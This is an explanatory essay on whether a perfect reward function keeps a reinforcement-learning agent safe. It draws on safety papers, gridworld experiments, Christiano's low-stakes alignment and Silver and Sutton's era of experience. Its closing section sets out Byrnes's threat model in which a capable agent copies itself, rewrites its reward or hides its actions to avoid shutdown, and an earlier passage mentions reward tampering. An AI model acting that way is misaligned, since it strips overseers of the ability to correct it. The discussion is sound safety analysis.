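# Is a perfect reward function enough for safe behaviour? Harm from consequences an agent cannot foresee

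## What a reward function tells an agent and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical scores. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number. Designers build or train the agent to make its score as large as possible over time. Much AI safety research deals with reward functions that fail to capture what people want. But even an agent with a perfect reward function, one that ranks every outcome exactly as its designers would if they knew all about it, can still try something whose results it cannot predict, and those results may be terrible. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Some hold that a perfect reward function is not enough for safe behaviour, others that it is enough wherever someone can repair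 the mistakes, and others that a capable agent with the right objective would be careful without being told to.

### A robot with three rooms and two actions

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the basic set-up as a loop. At each time step the agent observes its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation. The dynamics are the probabilities that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation. A policy is the probability, in each situation, that the agent takes each action open to it.

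A hypothetical household robot works in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a cellar. It can either clean the room it is in or roll through the next door. The owners care most about the kitchen floor, so the robot earns 2 points for each minute of cleaning there and 1 point for each minute of cleaning in the hall. It earns nothing for rolling from one room to another. The cellar is flooded, and the robot loses 5 points for every minute it spends there. We assume that these numbers are exactly what the owners want.

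| Room | Action | Reward | Next room in fact | Next room as the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Clean | 2 | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Kitchen | Roll on | 0 | Hall | Hall |
| Hall | Clean | 1 | Hall | Hall |
| Hall | Roll on | 0 | Cellar | Kitchen |
| Cellar | Clean | −5 | Cellar | Cellar |
| Cellar | Roll on | −5 | Cellar | Cellar |

The last column shows the robot's world model, its beliefs about the dynamics. One of the six entries is wrong. The robot was trained in a flat where the far door of the hall led back to the kitchen, but in this house that door opens onto the cellar steps, which the robot cannot climb.

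A sensible agent does not choose by the next minute's reward alone. Sutton and Barto have it maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the very next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes far-sighted. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

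Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $r(s,a)$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the next situation. $V(s')$ is the total discounted reward from $s'$ onwards if the agent acts as well as possible, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next situations, weighted by their probabilities. The designers supply $r$, but the probabilities depend on the house, and the agent has only its model of them.

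With γ at 0.9, a steady reward of $c$ per minute forever adds up to 10$c$, so cleaning the kitchen indefinitely is worth 20 and sitting in the cellar indefinitely is worth −50. The robot is in the hall and expects rolling on to take it to the kitchen. It calculates that rolling on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while cleaning the hall for another minute and then rolling on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so it rolls on. But rolling on actually takes it to the cellar, so the true value is 0 + 0.9 × (−50) = −45. The best policy would have been to stay and clean the hall, for a total of 10.

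The reward column is correct. The robot also knows how bad the cellar is and that it could never get out. But its estimate of $Q$ for one action is off by 63 points because of one false belief about a door.

More practice is the usual cure for bad estimates. An agent can keep an average of the returns that followed each action in each situation, and Sutton and Barto point out that these averages converge to the true action values as the number of trials approaches infinity. For the hall door the number of trials is zero, and the first one is the accident. (The cellar is a trap, a situation from which no later behaviour can win back what was lost.)

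In the three-room house the harm shows up only in later rewards, but a mistake about the dynamics can also make the agent misjudge the immediate reward, $r(s,a)$. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Each can earns 1 point, and the robot loses 3 points whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. If it searches on a low battery, the battery survives with probability β and dies with probability 1 − β. The expected immediate reward for searching is therefore β times the expected haul of cans, minus 3(1 − β). If the expected haul is one can, a robot that puts β at 0.9 expects a reward of 0.6, but if β is really 0.1 the correct figure is −2.6. The designers may have set the rewards for the can and the rescue perfectly, but those rewards are attached to outcomes, and the robot is wrong about how likely each outcome is.

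An agent can also misjudge an action when it knows all the relevant facts. Sutton and Barto remark that a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Backgammon has known rules and about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that computing its exact values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Even with a correct reward function and a correct world model, an agent must still calculate the value of its actions, and in most cases of interest it can only approximate the answer.

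### Two meanings of "perfect"

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward signal to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." A chess program should receive reward only for winning, because one that also earns points for capturing pieces may find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. Knowledge of how to win belongs in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. On this understanding, a reward function is perfect if it assigns the right number to each outcome, as the reward column of the table does.

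In a stronger sense, a perfect reward function would give each *action* a number reflecting everything the action will lead to. That number is the action value $Q$, computed with the true dynamics, rather than a reward in the ordinary sense. An agent that has the correct $Q$ for every action can behave optimally by picking the action with the highest value, without knowing anything about its environment. Sutton and Barto single out this property as the attraction of action values.

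In reward shaping, designers assign a number φ, the potential, to every situation and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step. These additions leave the best policy unchanged whatever the potential, but a good potential can make that policy much quicker to find. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of agents that track a smell to its source, argues that the best potential would be the optimal value function, up to sign and an additive constant. In the three-room house, the true values are 20 for the kitchen, 10 for the hall and −50 for the cellar. With these as potentials, cleaning the hall scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and rolling on from the hall to the cellar scores 0 + 0.9 × (−50) − 10 = −55. If the robot could look up these scores before it moved, it would avoid the cellar by looking only one step ahead.

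But whoever wrote −55 in that row had to know where the door leads. The olfactory-search paper acknowledges in passing the general point that nobody starts with the optimal value function, and that anyone who did would not need the calculation.

If a "perfect" reward function includes complete foresight of what each action will cause, it is trivially enough for safe behaviour. The dispute is about the weaker meaning, in which the function assigns the right value to every outcome but doesn't predict which action leads to which outcome. Even this is a strong assumption, because a novel action may produce a kind of outcome that no designer imagined, and the function must value that correctly too. The assumption is useful because it rules out harm from misvalued outcomes and leaves only harm from consequences the agent doesn't foresee.

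### Three classes of accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard classification of accidents, based on where in the process things went wrong. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office.

In the first class, the designers have specified the wrong objective, and maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data." For example, if the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes in the office, it may switch off its cameras.

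In the second class, the designers know the right objective, or could consult a person who does, but evaluating it takes too many resources to do often. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones. It can only occasionally ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, so it usually has to extrapolate from a few answers.

In the third class, the objective is correct and the agent would behave correctly "were the system to have perfect beliefs." Its beliefs are bad because it had too little training data or badly chosen data, or because its model is too simple for its environment. Amodei and colleagues place two research problems in this class. Safe exploration means learning what actions do without causing serious harm. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional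 shift is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those in which it acts. For example, a robot that has never encountered an animal may wash the office pets with soap. They add that a machine-learning system in unfamiliar conditions often performs badly while remaining confident that it is performing well, which makes such cases worse.

These definitions let us test a case by asking whether the harm would go away if the agent had perfect beliefs about the dynamics but the same reward function. The harm from the wet mop would go away if the reward function penalises fires. So would the harm from the robot in the hall, because that robot would stay where it was. The robot that switches off its cameras would still cause harm, and better foresight would, if anything, help it find the switch.

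Amodei and colleagues give a well-known example of harm that can result from an incomplete reward function even when the agent foresees it. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The robot may predict this in full detail, although people often tell the story as one about an agent that does not understand what it is doing. The prediction does not affect its choice, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

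Subtracting points for breaking the vase protects only the vase, and the agent could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues mention shorting out an electrical socket and damaging the walls. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the example of a factory, where rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy but penalizing it for everything it might break along the way is hard. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, deliberately leaves the objects it monitors out of the agent's reward. Penalizing damage to them would make the test trivial to pass, and passing would prove little because there are usually more side effects outside the test than anyone can list.

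These objections all concern incomplete reward functions. Turner and colleagues assume that a true reward function, which fully specifies the task, often exists, and that the designers have failed to write it down. A perfect reward function is by definition the true one, so it accounts for every vase. A robot that breaks a vase its reward function left out is therefore no evidence about whether a perfect one would be enough for safe behaviour.

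In a second version of the story, the reward function counts the vase at its full worth. The robot pulls a cloth off a table to wash it, not realizing that the vase is standing on the cloth, and the vase breaks. In both versions the breakage is a side effect, meaning an effect other than the one for which the robot chose the action. Only the second breakage is also an unforeseen effect, meaning one to which the robot's world model gave little or no probability when the robot acted.

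A correct reward can also fail in two ways that are distinct from this one. An agent may learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded because the two coincided throughout training, as happened with an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. An agent may also tamper with its reward signal, which Amodei and colleagues regard as a real possibility because any reward, however abstract, is the output of a physical sensor or circuit. Neither failure requires the agent to be mistaken about what its actions do, and both are outside the dispute.

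In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind turned much the same division into an experiment. They built grid worlds of at most ten cells by ten, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers really want. They call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ, as with side effects, and a robustness problem if they are identical, as with safe exploration and distributional shift. In the worlds that test robustness, the agent therefore has, for practical purposes, a perfect reward function.

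A perfect reward function did not keep the agents safe. In one world, the agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each on one map, then moved the bridge by one cell. Their average scores on the altered map were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and some bumped into the same wall until time ran out. In another world, a robot that is not waterproof must find its way to a goal on an island. Both algorithms learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

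These were small networks trained from scratch, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neither algorithm was designed for such problems. The results show that a correct reward does not by itself make a learner cautious, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that has already learned what lava is. Leike and colleagues thought specification problems probably deserved higher priority. An agent would collect more reward if it became more robust, so it has an incentive to do so, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

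## The view that a perfect reward function is not enough

The robot in the hall had a correct reward function and still ended up in the cellar for good. People who think that a perfect reward function is not enough believe that any agent in unfamiliar surroundings is open to the same kind of accident. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A perfect reward function ranks outcomes, but it contains no information about which action leads to which outcome.
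2. An agent picks its actions by the outcomes it predicts, and its predictions come from its world model.
3. Experience does not settle what a novel action will do, whether the action is new altogether or a familiar one in a new situation.
4. Some outcomes are irreversible.
5. Therefore an agent with a perfect reward function can do lasting harm.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 2 describes how agents of this kind work. People disagree about premises 3 and 4. Some think a perfect reward function is enough in environments where someone can repair the agent's mistakes, and they deny premise 4 for those environments. If the robot could climb the cellar steps, it would lose a few points on one visit and learn where the door leads.

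Some people expect a capable agent to be careful without being told. They accept that some outcomes are irreversible, but they deny premise 3, at least for capable agents, because such agents can work out a good deal about actions they have never tried. They also point out that none of the argument's premises states that an agent will go ahead when it doesn't know what will happen.

The robot in the hall went ahead because it gave the cellar zero probability. If it had given the cellar a probability of $p$, rolling on would have been worth 18(1 − $p$) − 45$p$, or 18 − 63$p$, against 10 for staying to clean the hall. It would have stayed if $p$ were above 8/63, about 13%. At 5% it would have rolled on, and its owners would have little reason to complain, because its rewards are exactly theirs and the gamble was a good one on its evidence. So the argument shows more than bad luck only if the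 agent's world model gives the disaster too little probability. How often that happens depends largely on how world models come to be incomplete.

### Side effects and incomplete models

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) argue that an agent can pursue a legitimate objective that matches its user's goals and still cause harm through ignorance, so an undesired side effect does not always mean that the agent has the wrong values.

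On this view, some ignorance is unavoidable, because designers can't list every condition that an action needs in order to work, or every indirect consequence it may have. Training in a simulator doesn't solve this, because the people who build simulators also leave things out. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect beforehand: side effects are inherently hard to foresee, developers often deploy a system in settings unlike those in which they tested it, and many side effects are bad only because of personal or cultural preferences that are hard to encode.

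The last of these reasons is about what people want, which a perfect reward function would capture. This affects how much the paper's thesis proves. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) formally defines the agent's "model" as its possible situations, actions, transition probabilities *and* reward function. A model can therefore be incomplete because it omits a fact about the dynamics or because it omits something people care about.

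Their main example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything relevant to moving the box, but not what happens when the box crosses a rug, so the robot dirties the rug. They propose that either a person rearranges the room or the robot learns a penalty for such effects from feedback and then plans again. But the penalty is an addition to the reward function, and a perfect one would have included it from the start. The example would count against a perfect reward function being enough only if the robot also failed to foresee the dirt.

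So they establish that a sensible objective is not enough, which is a weaker claim than the one in dispute. They also classify side effects by seven properties:

| Property | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from mild to safety-critical | A driverless car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is at the safety-critical end |
| Reversibility | Whether the agent or someone else can undo the effect | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
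| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without the effect | A car can't avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
| Frequency | Whether the effect is common or rare | A robot pushing a box will often dirty rugs in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Whether the effect always follows from the same conditions | A robot that slips may or may not scratch the wall |
| Observability | How much of the effect the agent can perceive | A robot may see the scratch it has made, or only part of it, or nothing |
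| Exclusivity | Whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its task | A dirty rug doesn't stop the robot from delivering the box |

Severity and reversibility matter most to the argument, because its conclusion is about lasting harm. But Saisubramanian and colleagues deliberately focus on moderate harms. They say that developers generally design and test for catastrophic failures before deployment, and that lesser harms are more frequent and get less attention. Their work is good support for the claim that agents act on incomplete knowledge, but much weaker support for the claim that they will do something terrible as a result.

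### Gulls, puddles and a sleeper's hair

Would perfect beliefs alone have prevented the harm? By that test, the examples in Saisubramanian and colleagues come out differently from one another.

In 2017, gulls standing in the road stopped driverless cars that the company nuTonomy was testing in Boston. Saisubramanian and colleagues regard this as a clear case of a good objective with too little knowledge. The cars' objective was to avoid running into obstacles, which is what their users wanted, but they lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Oil & Gas 360's *Seagulls*, a reprint of a Quartz article, gives the same diagnosis. The electric cars were too quiet to bother the birds, so engineers programmed them to creep forward.

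Other accounts describe a failure to recognise the gulls rather than a failure to predict how they would react. According to The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*, which relies on the Boston Globe, one gull looked small enough to ignore but a dozen together looked like a single large, unidentifiable object. In its report to the city, nuTonomy (2017) mentions repeated encounters with gulls and says "we now identify them correctly."

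Either way the fault was in the cars' knowledge. A car with true beliefs would have crept forward, provided its reward function gave some weight to arriving. So the example passes the test, but it is an odd one for the argument, since the harm was a delay and the cars caused it by failing to try something new. (Standing still isn't always harmless, though. Beene, in *It’s No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can’t Hear You*, counts 31 collisions involving self-driving cars in California from the beginning of 2016. In 13 of them another road user ran into the back of a car that was driving itself, and Beene's report attributes such accidents partly to the cars' excessive caution.)

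In Saisubramanian and colleagues' hypothetical puddle example, a car that developers have carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks someone on the pavement. They explain that driving fast through puddles is optimal for a car that minimizes travel time, and that the car's model doesn't account for the undesirability of splashing people. But the reward function should specify what is undesirable. Even a car that could predict the path of every drop would drive straight through, because its reward function doesn't penalize splashing people. A perfect reward function would prevent this harm, as it would in the original vase example. The harm would be a case of missing knowledge if the reward function penalized splashing pedestrians and the car mistook a deep puddle for a damp patch.

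The vacuum cleaner is harder to classify. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reports that on January 3, 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in Changwon, South Korea, sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old woman sleeping on the floor. Paramedics freed her, and she lost several strands of hair but escaped serious injury. Saisubramanian and colleagues call the machine a Roomba and say that the problem emerged only once the product was on sale in Asia. The machine was apparently not a Roomba, since Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) notes that iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said it was not one of its models. It is still plausible that the problem arose from a change of setting, because people in South Korea commonly sit and sleep on the floor.

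The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* reports that the machine had "apparently" mistaken the hair for dust. If so, a penalty for pulling hair would not have stopped it, because it had not identified the hair as hair. But a household vacuum cleaner in 2015 probably had no such penalty. A machine rewarded only for covering the floor would run over a sleeper's hair even if it correctly identified the hair and predicted the harm. The vacuum cleaner probably lacked both the necessary information and the penalty, in which case supplying only one would not have been enough.

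### Can anyone fix the reward function in advance?

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (Plaut, 2026) starts from the premise that developers presumably would not release a system that misbehaved in training. If it misbehaves after release, the likely reason is that its situation has changed. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in testing, or harm from interactions between agents that are each safe alone. But he thinks that changes of situation are inevitable for an agent in the real world, and that they create uncertainty that no "universally correct" reward function, designed or learned in advance, can deal with.

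He considers three ways around this. Developers could try to cover every possible situation in training, but there are too many, and some that an agent will meet don't exist yet when it is trained. They could have people watch the agent constantly, but this becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and a person may be too slow to stop a bad action. A second AI system could do the watching instead, but it might also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Or developers could hope to train an agent that always generalizes correctly to situations it hasn't seen.

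Plaut objects to this last hope because the training data may not contain the answer. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients, and then works in a kitchen with a vase on the counter. Everything the robot saw in training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases, but the robot would then meet some other object that the data didn't cover.

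The coffee robot may correctly predict that its arm will knock the vase over and that the vase will shatter. The only thing it doesn't know is whether anyone minds. A perfect reward function would settle that by definition, so the example doesn't refute the claim that a perfect reward function would be enough. It gives us a reason to doubt that anybody will ever have one, which is a separate concern and arguably a more important one in practice.

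Plaut does have an example of the other kind, which he calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever and the other to a state that gives nothing forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which. Even if the reward function is perfect and the agent knows it in full, no strategy guarantees a good result, because the agent can only learn which action is which by taking one. This is the simplest case of premises 3 and 4 combined. Opponents can fairly reply that the example stipulates the agent's ignorance and that real agents usually have some information about what their actions will do.

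People understandably confuse not knowing what an action will do with not knowing whether the result matters. The two kinds of ignorance tend to occur together, because an unfamiliar situation often raises both questions. They also look the same to an onlooker, who sees only a broken vase. A learning agent often estimates action values directly from the scores it has received, and if an estimate is wrong, we can't tell from the number alone whether the agent was mistaken about where the action leads or about what the result is worth. The same remedy can also work for both. Plaut wants agents to ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and a mentor who moves the vase out of the way deals with both kinds of ignorance at once.

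But the two problems differ in who could supply the missing information. The owner of the vase can say what it is worth without knowing anything about robots. To find out whether pulling out the cloth will make the vase fall, the robot might try the same thing with a plastic cup. If the action is really novel, the owner may know no more than the robot about what will happen. Saisubramanian and colleagues draw a related distinction when they say that a robot may observe the scratch it has left on a wall without being aware that the scratch is undesirable. The robot won't learn that it is undesirable by observing it more.

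### Tests in which the reward is correct

Real cases are messy partly because nobody knows what a perfect reward function for a car or a vacuum cleaner would be. The robustness worlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 avoid this problem because their reward is correct by design. The set-up of the lava and island worlds explains much of why Rainbow and A2C did so badly in them.

In the lava world, the researchers trained the agents on a single map because training on many maps would have made the altered one familiar and the test too easy. According to Leike and colleagues, an agent could have passed either by looking where the lava is at each step and steering around it, or by learning the route that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change in the map does no harm. Training did not reward either behaviour over memorizing the shortest route. A successful crossing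 earns around 40 points and bumping into a wall for all 100 steps loses 100, so the agents, which averaged below −70 on the altered map, mostly failed.

In the island world, the agent receives its reward and its distance to the nearest water at each step. The designers meant the distance as a safety signal that a suitable agent could use to stay out of the water even while learning. Rainbow and A2C had no mechanism for using it, and they explored by taking random actions. Rainbow's actions were all random at first, and the random share took 900,000 steps to fall to 1%. Both algorithms eventually solved the island world, but only because each new episode started with an undamaged robot after the last one had broken in the water. With a single real robot, the experiment would have ended at the first accident.

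These results are now mainly of historical interest. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same worlds into text and gave them to four language models released in 2025, without any training on the task. The models saw a grid of characters and a list of available moves. The prompt did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, with these average scores:

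| Model | Island | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |
| Approximate maximum | 45 | 40 |

The island was no longer a problem, as the models reached the goal almost perfectly from the start. Presumably they already knew that water damages things that aren't waterproof, or at least guessed what the symbols stood for. This counts against premise 3 in its simplest form, because an agent with no experience of this island can still have plenty of relevant knowledge.

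The lava scores are still bad, but the reason seems to have changed, because the models correctly identified the lava. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao examined, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was level with the safe gap and moved up into the lava from the cell below. That is still a failure of knowledge rather than of values, but it is closer to a misstep than to trying something with unknown effects, since the mistake was about the model's position and not about what lava does. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2017, because the models had no first map to get used to and only half as many steps. The models weren't told the reward function, so the experiment can't show how a language model behaves when it has a perfect one.

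A third world comes closer to a real unforeseen effect. In it, Leike and colleagues' agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, it takes random actions 90% of the time and struggles to reach the coin. The standard version of Rainbow drank the whisky because it learns which actions would be best if it could carry them out reliably. A variant that learns from the results of the actions it actually takes, which are often random, learned to avoid the flask.

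*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a similar split among agents based on recent language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents with fixed instructions kept failing, with a score of −4, whether or not they reasoned step by step before acting. Agents that reviewed their rewards between rounds solved the problem after one round of three episodes. The reward was correct throughout, but it helped only agents that could look back at how the whisky had lowered their reward and then start again unaffected by it.

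## The view that it is enough when mistakes can be repaired

Some agents learned to leave the whisky alone by losing points, looking back and starting again. Some people think that an agent can learn most of what it needs this way. On this view, if someone corrects every mistake before it does much damage, the agent loses only a few points when something unexpected happens, and the designers' main job is to give it the right scores.

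The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed this view in 2021 and called it low-stakes alignment. A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions cannot do much harm, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Christiano argues that in a low-stakes situation designers don't have to anticipate tricky cases, because they can train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When the system encounters a new kind of case it may behave badly for a while, but the new cases soon become training data and it adapts. Because no single decision matters much, the mistakes it makes while adapting do little harm, and designers can tolerate distributional shift even if it keeps happening.

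This condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Christiano presents low stakes as an easier special case of the alignment problem, not as a description of the world. He wanted to study how to find a good objective without also having to work out how to make a system behave well in every possible situation.

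He could have assumed that the system is trying to maximize the true reward. But it's unclear what this means for a system that has learned from examples, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. If the stakes are low, the designers don't have to choose between them in advance, because they can score the unfamiliar cases when they arise. So the view doesn't require a perfect reward function, only correct scores for the cases on which the system trains.

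### How the losses add up

In the formal version, the system makes $T$ decisions. At step $t$ it receives an input and gives an output $y$. Christiano defines $U[t](y)$ as the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step, meaning that it behaves as its designers want. The number ρ is the largest difference one decision can make, so $U[t](y) - U[t](y')$ is never more than ρ for any two outputs $y$ and $y'$. The number $k$ is the retraining delay, so by the time the system makes decision $t + k$, it has learned from everything up to decision $t$.

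The aim is that the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned model's by no more than an amount of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose an aligned model would earn 100 points over three decisions. The actual system makes a poor first decision, after which even a perfectly aligned successor could reach only 99. The system's second decision is as good as the aligned model's. Its third loses 2 points, so the final total is 97. The system has lost 3 points, the sum of its losses at each step (1 + 0 + 2).

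Christiano's proof works in the same way. He takes the case $k = 1$ and writes $y[t]$ for the system's output and $y^*[t]$ for the aligned model's output at the same point. Giving the output $y[t]$ and being aligned from then on is the same thing as arriving at the next step and giving the aligned output there. Therefore $U[t+1](y^*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])$, and when we add up the losses, everything between the first term and the last cancels:

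$$U[1](y^*[1]) - U[T](y[T]) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( U[t](y^*[t]) - U[t](y[t]) \big)$$

The left-hand side is the regret, the gap between what an aligned model would have achieved and what the system did achieve. Each term on the right compares two outputs for the same input, one from the system at that moment and one from the aligned model. So the regret over the whole deployment is the difference in performance between two series of models. $U$ already includes the long-run consequences of each decision, so what remains is the ordinary learning question of how quickly a model that trains on each scored decision catches up with a better one.

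Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example in the direction that improves its score. According to the theory of online learning, the total gap for this method grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. A convex function is roughly bowl-shaped, so going downhill from anywhere leads to the bottom.

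The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so Christiano can't easily prove the bound for them, but he expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't prove the bound for neural networks.

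### The bound in numbers

Suppose that each decision is normally worth up to 1 point, so that a million decisions put a million points at stake. If we ignore constant factors, the bound gives these results:

| Largest loss from one decision (ρ) | Retraining delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Points at stake | Bound on the total loss | Share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
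| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000 times as much |

The first two rows show why the view is attractive. With a hundred times as many decisions, the loss is only ten times as large, so the share lost falls from 10% to 1%. That share would keep falling for as long as the system stayed in use.

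In the last row, one decision can lose everything. The bound on the loss is then ten billion points, but only a million are at stake, so the bound rules nothing out. The system may still do well, but retraining no longer guarantees that it will.

For any fixed ρ, a long enough deployment eventually makes the share lost small. But a trap does not have a fixed ρ. In the three-room house, a robot that is stuck in the cellar loses 5 points a minute when it could have been earning 1 point a minute in the hall. Without discounting, the wrong door costs about 6 points for every minute that remains, or roughly 6,000 points over 1,000 minutes. A longer deployment makes the mistake proportionally worse, and the bound grows faster than the total at stake. If the robot could climb the steps, it could be back in the hall after one minute in the cellar, and the excursion would cost 7 points however long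 the robot stayed in service. (Proofs in learning theory often assume for this reason that the agent can recover from any situation.)

### How much the objective has to know

Christiano's perfect objective scores a decision by its expected utility, including everything that follows from it. $U$ is therefore much closer to the action value $Q$ than to the reward column in the robot's table, and the objective already contains some foresight. The system still has something to learn, because it gets the score in training and can't look it up before it acts. But his argument doesn't show that a perfect reward function that only ranks outcomes is enough when mistakes can be repaired.

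The difference matters little when consequences appear quickly, because the system then learns the same thing from a reward that only scores outcomes. If they take a long time to appear, the evaluators must either predict them or wait for them, and waiting lengthens the retraining delay. In the third row of the table, increasing the delay from 10 decisions to 1,000 raises the bound to everything at stake, even though no single decision can lose more than 1 point.

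Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true $U$, since the best decision may depend on difficult facts that people get no feedback on for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what the evaluators believe, rather than in every possible course of events. Under this standard, an effect that neither the system nor the evaluators foresee doesn't count until it appears. That is tolerable if it appears soon and someone can undo it.

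He also concedes that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be very dangerous. Safeguards might slow every large change, so that it has to happen in thousands of small pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause a disaster if people didn't understand any of the pieces. Retraining would be fast enough, but nobody would know what to correct. A perfect objective would account for the damage in each piece, so the example shows how much such an objective would have to cover.

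### Correcting the agent from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more optimistic about repair. David Silver worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human writing. Rewards would come from measured results rather than from an expert's opinion of the agent's plan. For example, a fitness assistant might be rewarded based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

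Their agents would update their world models whenever their predictions turned out to be wrong, which would correct the robot's false belief about the door. User feedback would also change their reward. In the scheme Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network combines the measured signals into a reward, and feedback such as how satisfied the user is adjusts the network. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of independent learning.

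As a result, they argue, people can often correct a bad reward function step by step. They take the old example of an agent that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal long before that. They also think that the slowness of the physical world may act as a natural brake on the pace at which AI improves itself, since even an AI-designed drug needs real trials. (Slow trials also mean slow feedback, so this helps only to the extent that the harm is slow as well.)

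Silver and Sutton admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also point out that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in. This is awkward for the argument from repair, because mistakes would then go uncorrected for longer.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that correction comes too late for some plans. When an agent of the kind that Silver and Sutton describe considers a plan, it typically uses its learned estimate of the plan's value, not the reward function itself. The reward function corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. If the agent has by then copied itself to other computers or rewritten its own reward function, the correction may no longer have any effect.

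Byrnes also explains why repair has worked so well so far. Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like it, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this will keep working for some time. But an agent that is very good at planning will plan around likely obstacles, and if its aims differ from the developers', being switched off is one of those obstacles. It might hide what it is doing until nobody can switch it off. Success at repairing weaker agents would then be poor evidence that developers could repair stronger ones.

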